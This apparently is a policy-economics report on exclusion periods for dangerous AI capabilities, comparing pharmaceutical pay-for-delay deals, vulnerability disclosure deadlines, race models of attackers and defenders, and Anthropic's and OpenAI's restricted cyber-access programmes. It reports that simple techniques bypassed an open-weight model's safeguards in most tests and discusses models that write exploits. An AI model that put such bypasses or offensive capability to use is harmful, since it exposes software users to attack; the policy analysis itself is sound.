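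In 1998 Abbott Laboratories paid Geneva Pharmaceuticals to hold back a generic version of Hytrin, a drug for high blood pressure and enlarged prostates. The FTC's *Analysis to Aid Public Comment* (2000) describes its complaint against the two companies, which settled without admitting that they had broken the law. According to the complaint, on the day Geneva got approval to sell its capsules, it told Abbott it would launch them unless Abbott paid. The companies signed an agreement two days later.

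The complaint includes estimates of what each company stood to lose:

| | Amount per month |
|---|---|
| What Abbott believed Geneva would give up by waiting | $1m to $1.5m |
| What Abbott paid Geneva | $4.5m |
| Sales Abbott expected to lose to generics | About $31m |

The last figure comes from Abbott's forecast that it would lose more than $185 million of sales in six months. Lost sales overstate lost profit, so the most that Abbott would have paid was probably lower, but the gap between the two companies' losses was still very large. Abbott paid Geneva at least three times what it thought Geneva would earn by competing, yet this was only about 15% of the sales Abbott expected to protect.

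Under the agreement, Abbott paid Geneva monthly until a court ruled on the patent dispute. If Geneva won, Abbott would pay the same amount into escrow until the appeals were over, and Geneva would collect the money if the ruling was upheld. Geneva's promise also ended if another company's generic version entered the market, much like the substitute clause in the code-auditing example.

But Geneva could prevent other generics from entering the market. Under US law, the first company to apply for approval of a generic in this way could be the only generic seller for 180 days, and regulators could not approve another version until that period was over. The period would not begin until Geneva launched, and Abbott insisted that Geneva keep its right to the 180 days. By February 1999, at least one other manufacturer had met the requirements for approval but still could not sell its product. In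 the model's terms, Abbott had reduced λ to almost zero by paying one company.

An AI developer has no such right, and if it waits, others can still release a substitute. An incumbent in AI would therefore get less for its money than Abbott did, unless very few companies could build the capability.

Geneva stayed out of the market even after two courts had found Abbott's patent invalid. It launched its capsules in August 1999, after the companies learned of the FTC's investigation and ended the agreement. The companies later agreed to pay $30.7 million to refund customers and insurers in 18 states (FDAnews, *Abbott, Geneva Pharmaceuticals to Pay in $30.7 Million Settlement*), about as much as Abbott had expected to lose in sales each month.

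The Hytrin agreement was one of many. The FTC's *Pay-for-Delay* (2010) examined 218 final patent settlements between brand-name and generic companies from fiscal years 2004 to 2009. In 66 of them, the brand-name company compensated the generic company, which agreed to delay its entry. Weighted by the drugs' sales, these settlements kept generics off the market for an average of nearly 17 months longer than settlements without compensation.

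The FTC put the probability of such a large difference arising by chance at less than 1%. But the companies chose which disputes to settle with a payment, so the payments may not explain the whole difference. For example, brand-name companies might have been more willing to pay when their patents had longer left to run, and generic companies might have accepted later dates in those cases even without payment.

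Brand-name drug companies could compensate generic companies without paying cash. A brand-name company can sell its own generic version of a drug, which reduces the first generic company's income during its 180 days of exclusivity. In about a quarter of settlements with first applicants between 2004 and 2008, the brand-name company promised not to sell its own generic and the generic company agreed to a later entry date. An AI company could also compensate a competitor indirectly, for instance with cheap computing power or a guaranteed order for another product.

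### What users lose

Users have no say in these agreements, and the fee range takes no account of them. Let *U* be the amount that users lose for each year without the capability. Competition in the code-auditing market would transfer $100 million a year from the two companies to their customers through lower prices. Suppose that people who could not afford the old price would gain another $50 million, so that *U* is $150 million. The companies and users together benefit from a delay only if

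*L* > π + *U*

Here *L* is $300 million and π + *U* is $350 million, so the delay does more harm than good. With λ = 1, a one-year delay makes the two companies together about $61 million better off and the users about $91 million worse off. The fee doesn't appear in the inequality because it only moves money from one company to the other.

For drugs, the FTC estimated that such payments cost American buyers $3.5 billion a year. It expected new agreements to affect $3.2 billion of drug sales each year. Once a generic market matures, buyers save about 77% of their previous spending, because generics take 90% of prescriptions at prices 85% lower. Multiplying the affected sales by this saving and by the 1.42 years of extra delay gives $3.5 billion.

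That estimate depends heavily on how long the delays are and how many companies settle. The cost falls to $0.6 billion if the delay is half a year and there are fewer settlements, and rises to $7.5 billion if the delay is two and a half years and there are more. The FTC was also campaigning for a law against these agreements when it published the study, but even the lowest figure is a substantial loss for people who had no part in the negotiations.

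Shapiro (2001), in *Antitrust Limits to Patent Settlements*, proposes that companies be allowed to settle a patent dispute only if consumers can expect to do at least as well as they would if the litigation continued. Shapiro argues that there is almost always a settlement that meets this test and still raises the companies' joint profits. If so, companies that settle at consumers' expense could usually have settled profitably without making consumers worse off.

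The size of a payment can be evidence of its purpose. In *The Actavis Inference*, Edlin, Hemphill and colleagues discuss a US Supreme Court ruling that a reverse payment breaks antitrust law if it is meant to avoid competition. They argue that a large payment with no other explanation, together with delayed entry, supports the conclusion that it was. Abbott's payments illustrate the argument, because a company that pays three times what its competitor would have earned is probably protecting profits of its own.

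Users can benefit from a delay. If a capability would mostly help criminals break into their computers, *U* could be negative, and a payment to withhold it could benefit everyone except the criminals. In the model, the buyer would offer the same fee whether the delay helped or harmed users, if its own loss were the same, so a high price doesn't show that a capability is dangerous.

### Milestone payments in AI deals

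Amazon's investment in OpenAI depended partly on milestones. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to buy $15 billion of OpenAI's shares by the end of March and committed another $35 billion for later. According to Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), it could buy the later shares whenever it chose, but it had to buy all of them once OpenAI met "specified milestones" or listed on a US stock market, whichever came first. The commitment would expire at the end of 2028.

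The contract, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), is also public, but the milestones are blacked out. Amazon would have five business days to pay after OpenAI gave notice that it had met them. If either company broke the agreement, the other could ask a court to enforce it. GeekWire reported in *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works* that the $35 billion also depended on a separate commercial agreement between the two companies, and that Amazon's commitment would end if that agreement did.

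One of the milestones may have been AGI. While the companies were still negotiating, Muppidi, Gardizy and Holmes reported in *Amazon's $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI* that the money could depend on a stock market listing or on AGI. They cited three people who had communicated with OpenAI's executives. Altman later told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached", according to GeekWire. His statement doesn't settle whether AGI was a milestone, because reaching it would have started Amazon's payment rather than stopped it.

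Whatever the milestones were, they gave OpenAI a weaker incentive than a $35 billion bonus would have, because OpenAI had to give Amazon shares in return, at a fixed price of about $688 each. If the shares had doubled in value before OpenAI met a milestone, it would have had to sell them to Amazon for half their value. The guarantee was most useful to OpenAI if its value fell or other investors became hard to find.

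Amazon paid the later commitment without waiting for a listing, and gave no reason. It paid $13.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and the remaining $21.3 billion after 30 June, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*.

*500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, a Chinese report by 张 that relays the Financial Times, states that OpenAI had met neither of the reported conditions. It cites unnamed sources who linked Amazon's decision to the April changes in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. If they are right, Amazon's decision depended on whether it could sell OpenAI's products, and the technical milestone had little effect on when it paid.

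Amazon has also committed up to $33 billion to Anthropic and had paid $18 billion of it by the same date, according to 张. Some of Google's funding for Anthropic depends on revenue targets. Such targets give a developer a reason to release products sooner, which is the opposite effect of a payment for delay.

The published terms of OpenAI's deals with Microsoft and Amazon, and of Anthropic's deals with its cloud suppliers, include no payment solely for holding a capability back. Such payments could still exist elsewhere, because the companies have redacted important parts of these contracts and have not published many others. Two competitors that agreed on such a payment would also have good reason to keep it secret.

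## How long an exclusion period should last

A developer and a buyer can agree on a price for a delay of any length, but the price does not show how long the delay should last. If the delay is meant to let defenders fix their software before attackers can use a new capability, it helps only until attackers get a substitute. Meanwhile, everyone outside the chosen group has to do without the capability. Security researchers faced a similar choice long before AI models could find software flaws.

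### Deadlines for fixing software flaws

A researcher who finds a flaw in a company's software usually reports it privately, so that the company can write a patch before attackers learn of it. But if the researcher promised to keep the flaw secret until the patch was ready, the company would have little reason to hurry, since its customers suffer much of the harm from an attack.

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a public body that sets the date for disclosing a vulnerability and a company that then decides when to release its patch. It finds that the company typically patches later than would be best for society. The best deadline therefore gives the company time to write a patch but is short enough to make it hurry. In the model, a longer deadline doesn't always improve the patch's quality, despite the common worry that short deadlines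 lead to bad patches.

The usual deadline became 90 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, adopted it after more than a decade of letting companies choose the date. During that decade, many fixes took over six months and some never came (Project Zero 2019, since updated). By July 2025, the team had reported 2,131 flaws under the deadline, and companies had fixed 95.5% of them in time. This is consistent with the theory, though Project Zero was assessing its own policy and companies might have become faster anyway.

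A patch protects users only once they install it, so from 2021 Project Zero kept the details private for another 30 days if the company had met the deadline. Willis (2025) calls this "90+30".

AI has made both periods less useful. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that Project Zero had dropped the extra 30 days because attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Attackers are also more likely to find the same flaw during the 90 days. Project Zero will cut that deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Anthropic gives a similar reason in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) for cutting its deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027.

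Even an exclusion period of a few days can be too long. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a Linux flaw that its finder had agreed to keep secret for five days. Others discovered it independently and broke the embargo within hours.

Project Zero still chose to shorten its deadline gradually. Software companies had warned that a sudden cut would expose users to unfixed flaws, and that some companies might stop trying to meet a deadline they considered impossible. Anthropic will also negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure.

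Project Zero's new deadline is a fixed date, which leaves less to argue about, as in the Microsoft licence. It no longer depends on whether the company has fixed the flaw. Agreeing on that often took several rounds of discussion, and AI now finds too many flaws for the team to negotiate over each one.

An exclusion period for an AI model resembles one of these deadlines, with the early users in the software company's position. But each deadline covers a single flaw with a single patch, while a model might find thousands of flaws in software that its early users don't control.

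### Who a delay holds back

Commey compares four policies for a model that both attackers and defenders could use:

- controlled access, in which the developer hosts the model or limits who can use it
- a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model immediately and the developer publishes the weights later
- immediate publication of the weights with safeguards
- immediate publication with minimal restrictions

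In this model, a release means publishing the weights. The results don't directly apply to a developer that ends an exclusion period by selling hosted access, because the developer could still monitor users and withdraw the model.

Commey divides the people affected into three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute while the model is restricted. Opportunistic attackers would use a public model but have little chance of getting a substitute. Defenders, who include the many people and organisations that maintain software, often lack the money or contacts to get a substitute.

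Substitutes arrive at random at a constant yearly rate, as in the model of fees for delay, but each group has its own rate. A group's total rate is the sum of its rates for each route. For example, attackers with a rate of 0.2 for theft, 0.25 for distillation and 0.5 for a competitor's release would have a total rate of 0.95.

Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers get a substitute at a rate of 0.95 per year and defenders at 0.70 per year. At these rates, attackers wait an average of 1.05 years and defenders 1.43 years. The rates are illustrative and not estimated from data.

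At these rates, after one year of restriction, attackers have a 61% chance of having a substitute and defenders have a 50% chance. Immediate release would give both groups the capability, adding 39 percentage points to the attackers' chance and 50 to the defenders', so restriction holds back the defenders more.

The opposite happens if defenders find substitutes more easily. With rates of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, release adds 82 points for attackers and 22 for defenders. The comparison also depends on how useful the capability is to each side. If it is several times more useful for attack than for defence, release can help attackers more even when they would have found a substitute sooner than defenders.

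In a simplified version of the model, there can be a rate of substitution above which broad release becomes better than permanent control. Let *H* be the total harm, in today's money, if sophisticated attackers have the capability from the start. Under control they get it later, which reduces the harm to *H*λ/(λ + *r*), where λ is their rate of substitution and *r* is the discount rate. Let *N* be the net benefit of everything else that release changes, such as better defence, wider use, opportunistic misuse and the risk of being unable to recall the model. Release is better if *N* is greater than the harm that control would have prevented:

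*N* > *Hr*/(λ + *r*)

If *N* is positive, this is the same as

λ > *r*(*H*/*N* − 1)

If *H* is $1 billion, *N* is $400 million and *r* is 0.35, release is better when λ is above 0.525, meaning sophisticated attackers would find a substitute within 1.9 years on average. If *N* is instead $200 million, release is better only if they would find one within about 8.6 months on average. If opportunistic misuse is so harmful that *N* is negative, control is better no matter how quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes.

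### Whether defenders finish in time

Giving defenders a model does not protect them until they have found flaws and written, tested and installed patches. Commey assumes that they finish this work at a random time, with a rate of μ a year, and calculates the chance that they finish before attackers get a substitute and before the window ends.

The probability density of defenders finishing at time *t* is μ*e*^(−μ*t*), and the chance that attackers still have no substitute is *e*^(−λ*t*). Multiplying these and adding up the results from the start of the window to its end at τ gives

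chance of protection in time = μ/(μ + λ) · (1 − *e*^(−(μ+λ)τ))

The fraction μ/(μ + λ) is the chance that defenders would win the race if the window never ended. The rest of the formula is the chance that somebody has won by time τ. A longer window raises only this second part, so it can't help much once the race is probably over.

| Length of window | μ = 2.5, λ = 0.95 | μ = 2.5, λ = 2.4 | μ = 0.5, λ = 4 |
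|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| 6 months | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| 1 year | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| No end | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.11 |

The first column uses Commey's baseline rates, with defenders taking about five months on average. Extending the window from three months to a year adds 28 percentage points to the chance of success, but keeping the model restricted forever adds only another two. In the last column, defenders take two years on average and attackers find a substitute in three months, so even a permanent window can succeed in only one case in nine.

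The middle column is based on a real substitute, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could build complete cyberattacks on its own, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview could. The paper was published about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3's weights are public, and simple techniques bypassed its safeguards in 64% to 100% of the paper's simulated tests. If five months were the average wait for a substitute, λ would be 2.4.

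One model is weak evidence about an average, and the researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu. But Commey cites a similar estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute, which in July 2026 put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind comparable closed ones on cybersecurity tasks. Commey cautions that such a lag doesn't measure how long a particular attacker has to wait. An attacker might steal a model before a comparable one is public, or need extra months to learn to use the public one.

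The constant rate may also make the formula too pessimistic, because it treats a substitute as equally easy to produce on the first day and in the fifth month, although building one takes time. If attackers had to wait exactly five months, defenders working at the baseline speed would have a 65% chance of finishing first, compared with at most 51% in the table.

Helping defenders work faster can be better than giving them more time. A three-month window would succeed 65% of the time if defenders worked twice as fast as in the baseline, compared with 60% for a six-month window at the baseline speed.

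The length of the window could affect how fast early users work, as deadlines do for software companies, but Commey treats the two as independent. If early users with a year to finish worked only half as fast as those with six months, their chance of finishing in time would fall from 60% to about 51%, even though they had twice as long.

The formula describes one typical deployment by the selected defenders, so a high chance of success doesn't mean that the window protects most people. Even if those defenders secure their own systems, attackers can still target a hospital that had no early access and hasn't secured its own.

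### The best window in Commey's simulation

With the baseline values, the best policy is a defender-first window of 1.72 years. Commey capped windows at two years and warns against treating a result so close to that cap as a recommendation. The window scores only 0.045 units better than immediate publication with safeguards, compared with 0.39 units better than permanent control.

Commey's model favours a window of 1.72 years mainly because of how much weight it gives to misuse and irreversibility. The chance of protecting defenders in time hardly rises after the first year. At the start, each extra year of delay avoids 0.21 units of opportunistic misuse and a further 0.13 units of loss by postponing an irreversible release. It also loses 0.17 units of benefits from wider use and 0.10 to the delay itself, but the gains are larger. Even if one leaves out the contest between sophisticated attackers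 and defenders, the baseline values favour a window of about 1.6 years.

Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, including the rates of substitution, the amount of misuse and the cost of delay. Immediate publication with safeguards was best in 43.6% of the combinations, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and publication with minimal restrictions in 6.8%.

These percentages depend on which values Commey chose to try, so they are not probabilities that each policy is right. When the inputs varied over narrower ranges, controlled access ranked first in only 7.7% of cases. Over wider ranges it ranked first in 32.3%, almost as many as publication with safeguards, at 33.4%. Controlled access also ranked first far more often when there was more opportunistic misuse, in 38.2% of cases in the highest quarter of the misuse range compared with 2.5% in the lowest.

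Many of the window's wins were also very small. It beat the next-best policy by less than 0.01 units in 118 of its 642 wins. In some cases where attackers found substitutes more than about twice as fast as defenders, the best window was either a few days or nearly two years, and neither was much better than immediate release. The simulation is more useful for showing which facts matter than for deciding how long the window should last.

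### A week-by-week race between attackers and defenders

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the race as a game between a laboratory, a defender and an attacker. The laboratory first chooses whether to release a new model to both sides immediately, withhold it from both, or give the defender exclusive access for a set number of weeks. The defender and attacker then compete over one or more software flaws for up to 48 weeks.

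The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then take nine weeks to install the patch everywhere. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build a way to exploit it, and can also work backwards from the patch once it ships. Each week, each player attempts one step, and the chance of success depends on which AI model that player has.

Nobody has measured these weekly chances directly, so the researchers asked five copies of GPT-5.1 to estimate them, each playing a different expert, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. Each copy read the same benchmark results and model documentation, then estimated the chance that a given model would complete a step in a week. For Mythos Preview, the average estimates ranged from 26% for building an exploit to 37% for testing a patch.

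Language models can be good forecasters, but five roles played by the same model probably share many of its mistakes. The differences between their estimates may therefore understate the real uncertainty.

The estimates show why a better model may not help the defender if the attacker gets it too. Dividing one by each weekly chance gives the average number of weeks for that step, and adding these averages gives the times below. These times don't account for the possibility that the attacker works backwards from a patch.

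| Model used | Attacker has a working exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

If both sides move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the attacker saves 4.6 weeks and the defender only 3.0. Installation still takes nine weeks. But if only the defender gets Mythos Preview, the patch ships at 10.2 weeks on average, before the attacker is ready at 11.7.

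The full game gives a similar result. As both sides advanced together from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks became more frequent and the defender's losses hardly changed. Giving the defender early access reduced both attacks and losses. When there were two flaws to fix, the laboratory's best choice for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks of exclusive access.

To test this, the researchers used a game with one flaw and, for each of four successive model releases, drew new capability figures 150 times from the range of the panel's estimates. Early access for the defender was the laboratory's best choice in 80% to 95% of the draws, depending on the release. The share was highest for Mythos Preview, whose largest improvements were in attack skills.

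Those percentages support giving defenders some head start, but they are much weaker evidence for how long it should last. For Mythos Preview, the typical best window was 12 weeks with one flaw and 24 weeks with two. The game never includes more than three flaws because the calculations become too large, whereas early users of Mythos Preview found more than 10,000.

The best length for an exclusion period also depends on how much the laboratory loses by waiting. The researchers could not find this in public data, so they assumed that each week of delay costs the laboratory a twentieth of the damage that a week of attacks would cause if nobody had patched the flaw. If the attacks would cause $200 million of damage a week, the laboratory would lose $10 million a week. They chose this value from a range in which the best exclusion period was neither zero nor the maximum. For Mythos Preview,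 early access remained the best choice across the costs they examined, but higher costs shortened the best exclusion period.

### Where the two models disagree

| | Commey | Landolt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers during the window | May get a substitute at any time | Have only the previous model |
| Defenders | Many, but only some get early access | One, with immediate access |
| Becoming protected | One random delay | Several steps, then gradual installation |
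| Opportunistic misuse | Included | Left out |
| Cost of being unable to recall a model | Included | Left out |
| Longest window allowed | 2 years | 48 weeks |
| Best window in the main example | 1.72 years | 24 weeks |

The most important disagreement is over whether attackers can improve during the window. Landolt and colleagues assume that attackers can't improve until the laboratory releases its model, so the defender keeps its full advantage for 24 weeks. In Commey's model, a substitute can remove that advantage while the developer is still withholding its own AI model. GLM-5.3 arrived around the end of a 24-week window, and the defender's advantage over attackers who found another route would have ended sooner.

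They also disagree about what a public release does for defenders. Landolt and colleagues assume a single defender, who gets the new model immediately unless the laboratory withholds it from everyone, so a public release helps only the attacker. Commey includes defenders who had no early access. In Commey's baseline, the selected group provides less than half the reach of a public release, so there is more to gain from ending the window.

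But Commey's baseline favors public release in another way. It assumes that selected defenders need about five months on average to turn access into protection, while everyone can use a publicly released model effectively at once. When Commey added delays after a public release, immediate publication beat the exclusion period only if defenders became effective sooner than sophisticated attackers. Defenders might not, because they have more steps to complete, according to Landolt and colleagues.

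The models by Commey and by Landolt and colleagues agree more about whether to have an exclusion period than about how long it should last. Both support giving selected defenders a head start when they can act quickly and attackers can't yet get a substitute. Neither provides good evidence for a particular length, because Commey assumes the important rates and Landolt and colleagues rely on a language model's estimates.

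### Why developers and the public prefer different windows

A developer that chooses its own exclusion period considers its own costs and revenue, but it may bear only a small share of the damage from attacks and may ignore what other people lose while they wait. Commey models a private laboratory's goal as its profit minus the share of the harm it bears.

The formula for protecting defenders shows how much this could matter. Let *D* be the damage avoided if defenders are ready in time, and *K* the cost of delaying release by a year. Ignoring discounting, extending the window is worthwhile as long as *D*μ*e*^(−(μ+λ)τ) is greater than *K*. The best length is therefore

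τ = ln(*D*μ/*K*)/(μ + λ)

if *D*μ is greater than *K*, and zero otherwise.

Suppose that timely protection would avoid $1 billion of damage. A year's delay would cost the developer $200 million and other people $300 million. With the baseline rates, the best window depends on which of these amounts the person choosing it takes into account:

| Who chooses | Damage counted | Yearly cost counted | Preferred window |
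|---|---|---|---|
| Someone acting for the public | $1,000m | $500m | 5.6 months |
| Developer that bears a tenth of the damage | $100m | $200m | 24 days |
| Developer that counts all the damage but only its own cost of delay | $1,000m | $200m | 8.8 months |

The laboratory that Landolt and colleagues describe resembles the developer in the last row. It counts all of the defender's losses but none of the losses to customers who have to wait. Landolt and colleagues warn that the laboratory's own cost of delay could lead it to choose a window that is too short for society. They are right if society's only interest is preventing attacks, but the window could be too long if the lost benefits to other users also count.

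Some developers could profit from a longer exclusion period. If selected partners would pay $250 million a year for exclusive access and general release would earn $200 million, the developer would gain from extending the period even after every partner had fixed its software. Commey points out that controlled access can also keep customers dependent on the developer and give it data about their use. A developer would have even more reason to wait if a competitor paid it to delay release.

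A developer may also publish too early for commercial reasons, such as wanting its model to become a technical standard or to undercut a competitor's paid product. Other people would suffer much of the harm from misuse.

The person who finds a software flaw usually sets the deadline for the company that has to fix it. Project Zero loses no sales if another company needs 90 days instead of 30. But an AI developer that sets its own exclusion period has money at stake in every extra week.

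## Early access for selected partners: Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos Preview to be better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. It chose a group of organisations to use the model for defence and withheld it from everyone else. Software companies publish many of the flaws they fix, so outsiders can measure part of what the group did with its early access.

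### What Anthropic offered

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists twelve launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic itself. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but Anthropic did not name them.

Partners could use the model only for defensive work, on their own software and on open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. This work included penetration testing, in which a company attacks its own systems to see whether an intruder could get in.

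Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, more than four times what OpenAI later charged for GPT-5.6 Sol. Partners would share information with one another "to the extent they're able", and Anthropic would report publicly on the results within 90 days.

Anthropic gave the partners early access to Mythos Preview but did not publicly promise that it would be exclusive. It said that it had no plans to make the model generally available, and that it hoped to release models of similar ability once it had safeguards to block their most dangerous outputs. Anthropic itself would judge when those safeguards were sufficient.

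Rules that predate Glasswing excluded firms controlled from China and Russia. Anthropic does not offer its services in either country, and in September 2025 it also barred companies whose majority owners are in unsupported regions such as China, wherever those companies operate (Mosk, 2026, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*).

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic did not publish this list either, but the Financial Times reported that it included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*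 (2026).

### What the contracts leave unknown

Anthropic has not published its agreements with the partners. The public doesn't know how Anthropic divided the credits, how it distinguishes defence from attack, or what a partner would owe if an employee misused the model.

The confidentiality terms in the Glasswing agreements became known because Anthropic changed them. Babu (2026), in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*, quotes a spokesperson who said that Glasswing never had a specific non-disclosure agreement, but that the signed agreements contained confidentiality protections. Partners had asked for these protections, partly because they feared that attackers would target them. In May Anthropic told partners that they could generally share findings and tools with other companies, regulators, the press and the public. Until then, a partner that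 found a flaw in widely used code might have been unable to warn other companies that relied on it.

Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* give some idea of how its access programmes generally work. Applicants see any additional terms before they get access and must accept them. Anthropic can suspend or end a customer's access, and the additional terms determine how much notice, if any, it must give. For certain models, it can store and review what customers send and receive, even if it had agreed not to keep their data.

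### How OpenAI vets security professionals

OpenAI was already using a different approach. It sold GPT-5.5 to everyone but made the model refuse risky security requests. Defenders whose identity and purpose OpenAI had checked got fewer refusals. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for a smaller group that protected critical infrastructure, refused even less. OpenAI did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

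OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the three levels with a request to write an exploit for a published flaw. The ordinary model refused, while the model for verified defenders wrote the exploit. When the user then asked to run it against a live website, that model refused and GPT-5.5-Cyber complied.

OpenAI withheld a capability, but Anthropic withheld a whole model, so companies outside Glasswing also went without Mythos Preview's help with ordinary programming, which posed much less danger. Anthropic narrowed that gap in June with Fable 5, a generally available model that blocks risky security work.

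By late November 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes looked similar. OpenAI's is now called Daybreak. Anthropic expanded its own in October, as its *Cyber Verification Program* describes, and moved Glasswing's members into the top tier.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking reported flaws | Defense Access, for individuals and organisations | Daybreak Blue, for individuals and organisations |
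| Authorised attacks on a company's own or a client's systems | Red Team Access, for organisations only, up to 75 users | Daybreak Red, for organisations, with rare exceptions |
| Most restricted level | Specialized Access, for testing systems such as power grids, up to 25 users | GPT-6 Cyber, for Daybreak Red organisations with a separate approval |

Independent researchers can now get Anthropic's Mythos models for defensive work, but they can't normally get OpenAI's specialised cyber models. If they have only Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's newest general models refuse their requests as much as any other customer's. Anthropic excluded these researchers for about six months, from 7 April to 6 October.

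Anthropic publicly lists much of the evidence it wants from applicants. For example, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a year-old business registration, two certified testers and proof of recent work. OpenAI is vaguer about its criteria, which include an applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". But it states that buying its products doesn't guarantee approval and that customers can't resell their access.

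Anthropic and OpenAI can both take access away. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw it "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Customers can also lose access without misusing the models. OpenAI required existing individual users to meet new identity and account-security requirements by 1 October 2026, and it will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API in February 2027.

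### What the partners disclosed

Anthropic reported early results on 22 May in an update to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. That total doesn't show how many the partners would have found without Mythos Preview, which Mosk tried to estimate.

A disclosed software flaw normally gets an identifier on a shared list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Mosk collected all 176,384 entries published between January 2024 and October 2026, plus 720 flaws that appeared only in China's national database. The entries show whose product has the flaw, and Mosk identified who found it in 73% of cases, using company advisories and other records.

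The main comparison covers the six months before and after the launch. On one side are 13 partners, the original twelve and IBM, which joined in May. On the other are 267 Chinese firms, which make similar products but could not get the model at any point. To take a made-up case, if the partners' disclosures rose by 140% and the Chinese firms' by 10%, Mosk's method would attribute a rise of 118% to access, because 2.4/1.1 is 2.18. The equation is

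log(1 + *N*) = firm effect + month effect + β × access + error

*N* is the number of flaws in a firm's products that became public in a given month, and access is 1 once the firm has Mythos Preview and 0 otherwise. The firm effect allows for lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft always having more flaws than CrowdStrike, and the month effect allows for changes that affect all firms.

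Mosk found that β was 0.784, which means disclosures rose by about 120% (*e*^0.784 ≈ 2.19). That is about 36 more per partner per month, up from an average of 29 before the launch. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, which can do more damage than the median flaw, rose by about 150%, or 23 more a month.

The partners do not seem to have been publishing a backlog of old reports. The median time between reserving an identifier for a flaw and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22. Flaws credited to a partner's own staff rose from about 4 a month to 32.

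### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic chose partners for the importance of their software rather than at random. The Chinese firms are much smaller, averaging 0.6 disclosures a month each, and five of them account for about two thirds of the group's flaws. Mosk found no significant difference in trends before the partners got access, and no effect in a test that placed the launch a year earlier. But these checks can't rule out other changes at the partners in spring 2026, such as larger security budgets.

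The size of the effect depends on the comparison:

| Comparison | Estimated rise in partners' disclosures |
|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms | About 120% |
| Chinese firms and nine Russian firms | About 120% |
| 27 well-known Chinese technology firms | About 90% |
| 267 Chinese firms, separating out an earlier Claude model | About 63% |
| 26 large firms outside China, to May only | About 40% |

The Russian firms barely affect the result because they had only ten flaws in the whole period.

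The earlier Claude model, Opus 4.6, went on general release in February 2026, but Chinese firms could not use it. Separating out its effect may understate the effect of Mythos Preview, because the partners were already using both models in March.

The comparison with large firms elsewhere, such as Oracle, Intel and Adobe, is the most important check because these firms resemble the partners more closely. Its estimate of 40% is only weakly significant. Mosk ended this comparison in May because some of these firms may have joined Glasswing in June, and the short period could explain much of the difference. Even against the Chinese firms, the partners' disclosures were only about 27% above their February level in the first month of access and 68% in the second.

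Some of the 26 firms may also have had the model all along, as part of the unnamed group of 40. Cloudflare is one of the 26, yet Anthropic's May update describes what Cloudflare found with Mythos Preview. If several others had access too, 40% is an underestimate. A reasonable reading is that access substantially increased disclosures, but that "more than doubled" applies only to the comparison with Chinese firms.

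Disclosures are also a poor measure of discoveries. Cloudflare had found 2,000 flaws by 22 May, 400 of them serious, but Mosk's data contain no disclosures attributed to it in April or May. Cloudflare may have had little reason to publish flaws in services it runs itself, because it can fix them without asking customers to install anything. Across all 13 partners, Mosk estimates about 470 extra disclosures a month, far fewer than the 10,000 serious flaws that Anthropic reported after about a month.

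### Whether the flaws got fixed

Finding more flaws could have overwhelmed the people who fix them. Mosk tested this with reports from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes outside researchers' findings to software companies and records when a fix arrives. Partners took no longer to fix flaws than before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, which package open-source software for users, still typically shipped fixes for partners' flaws within a day.

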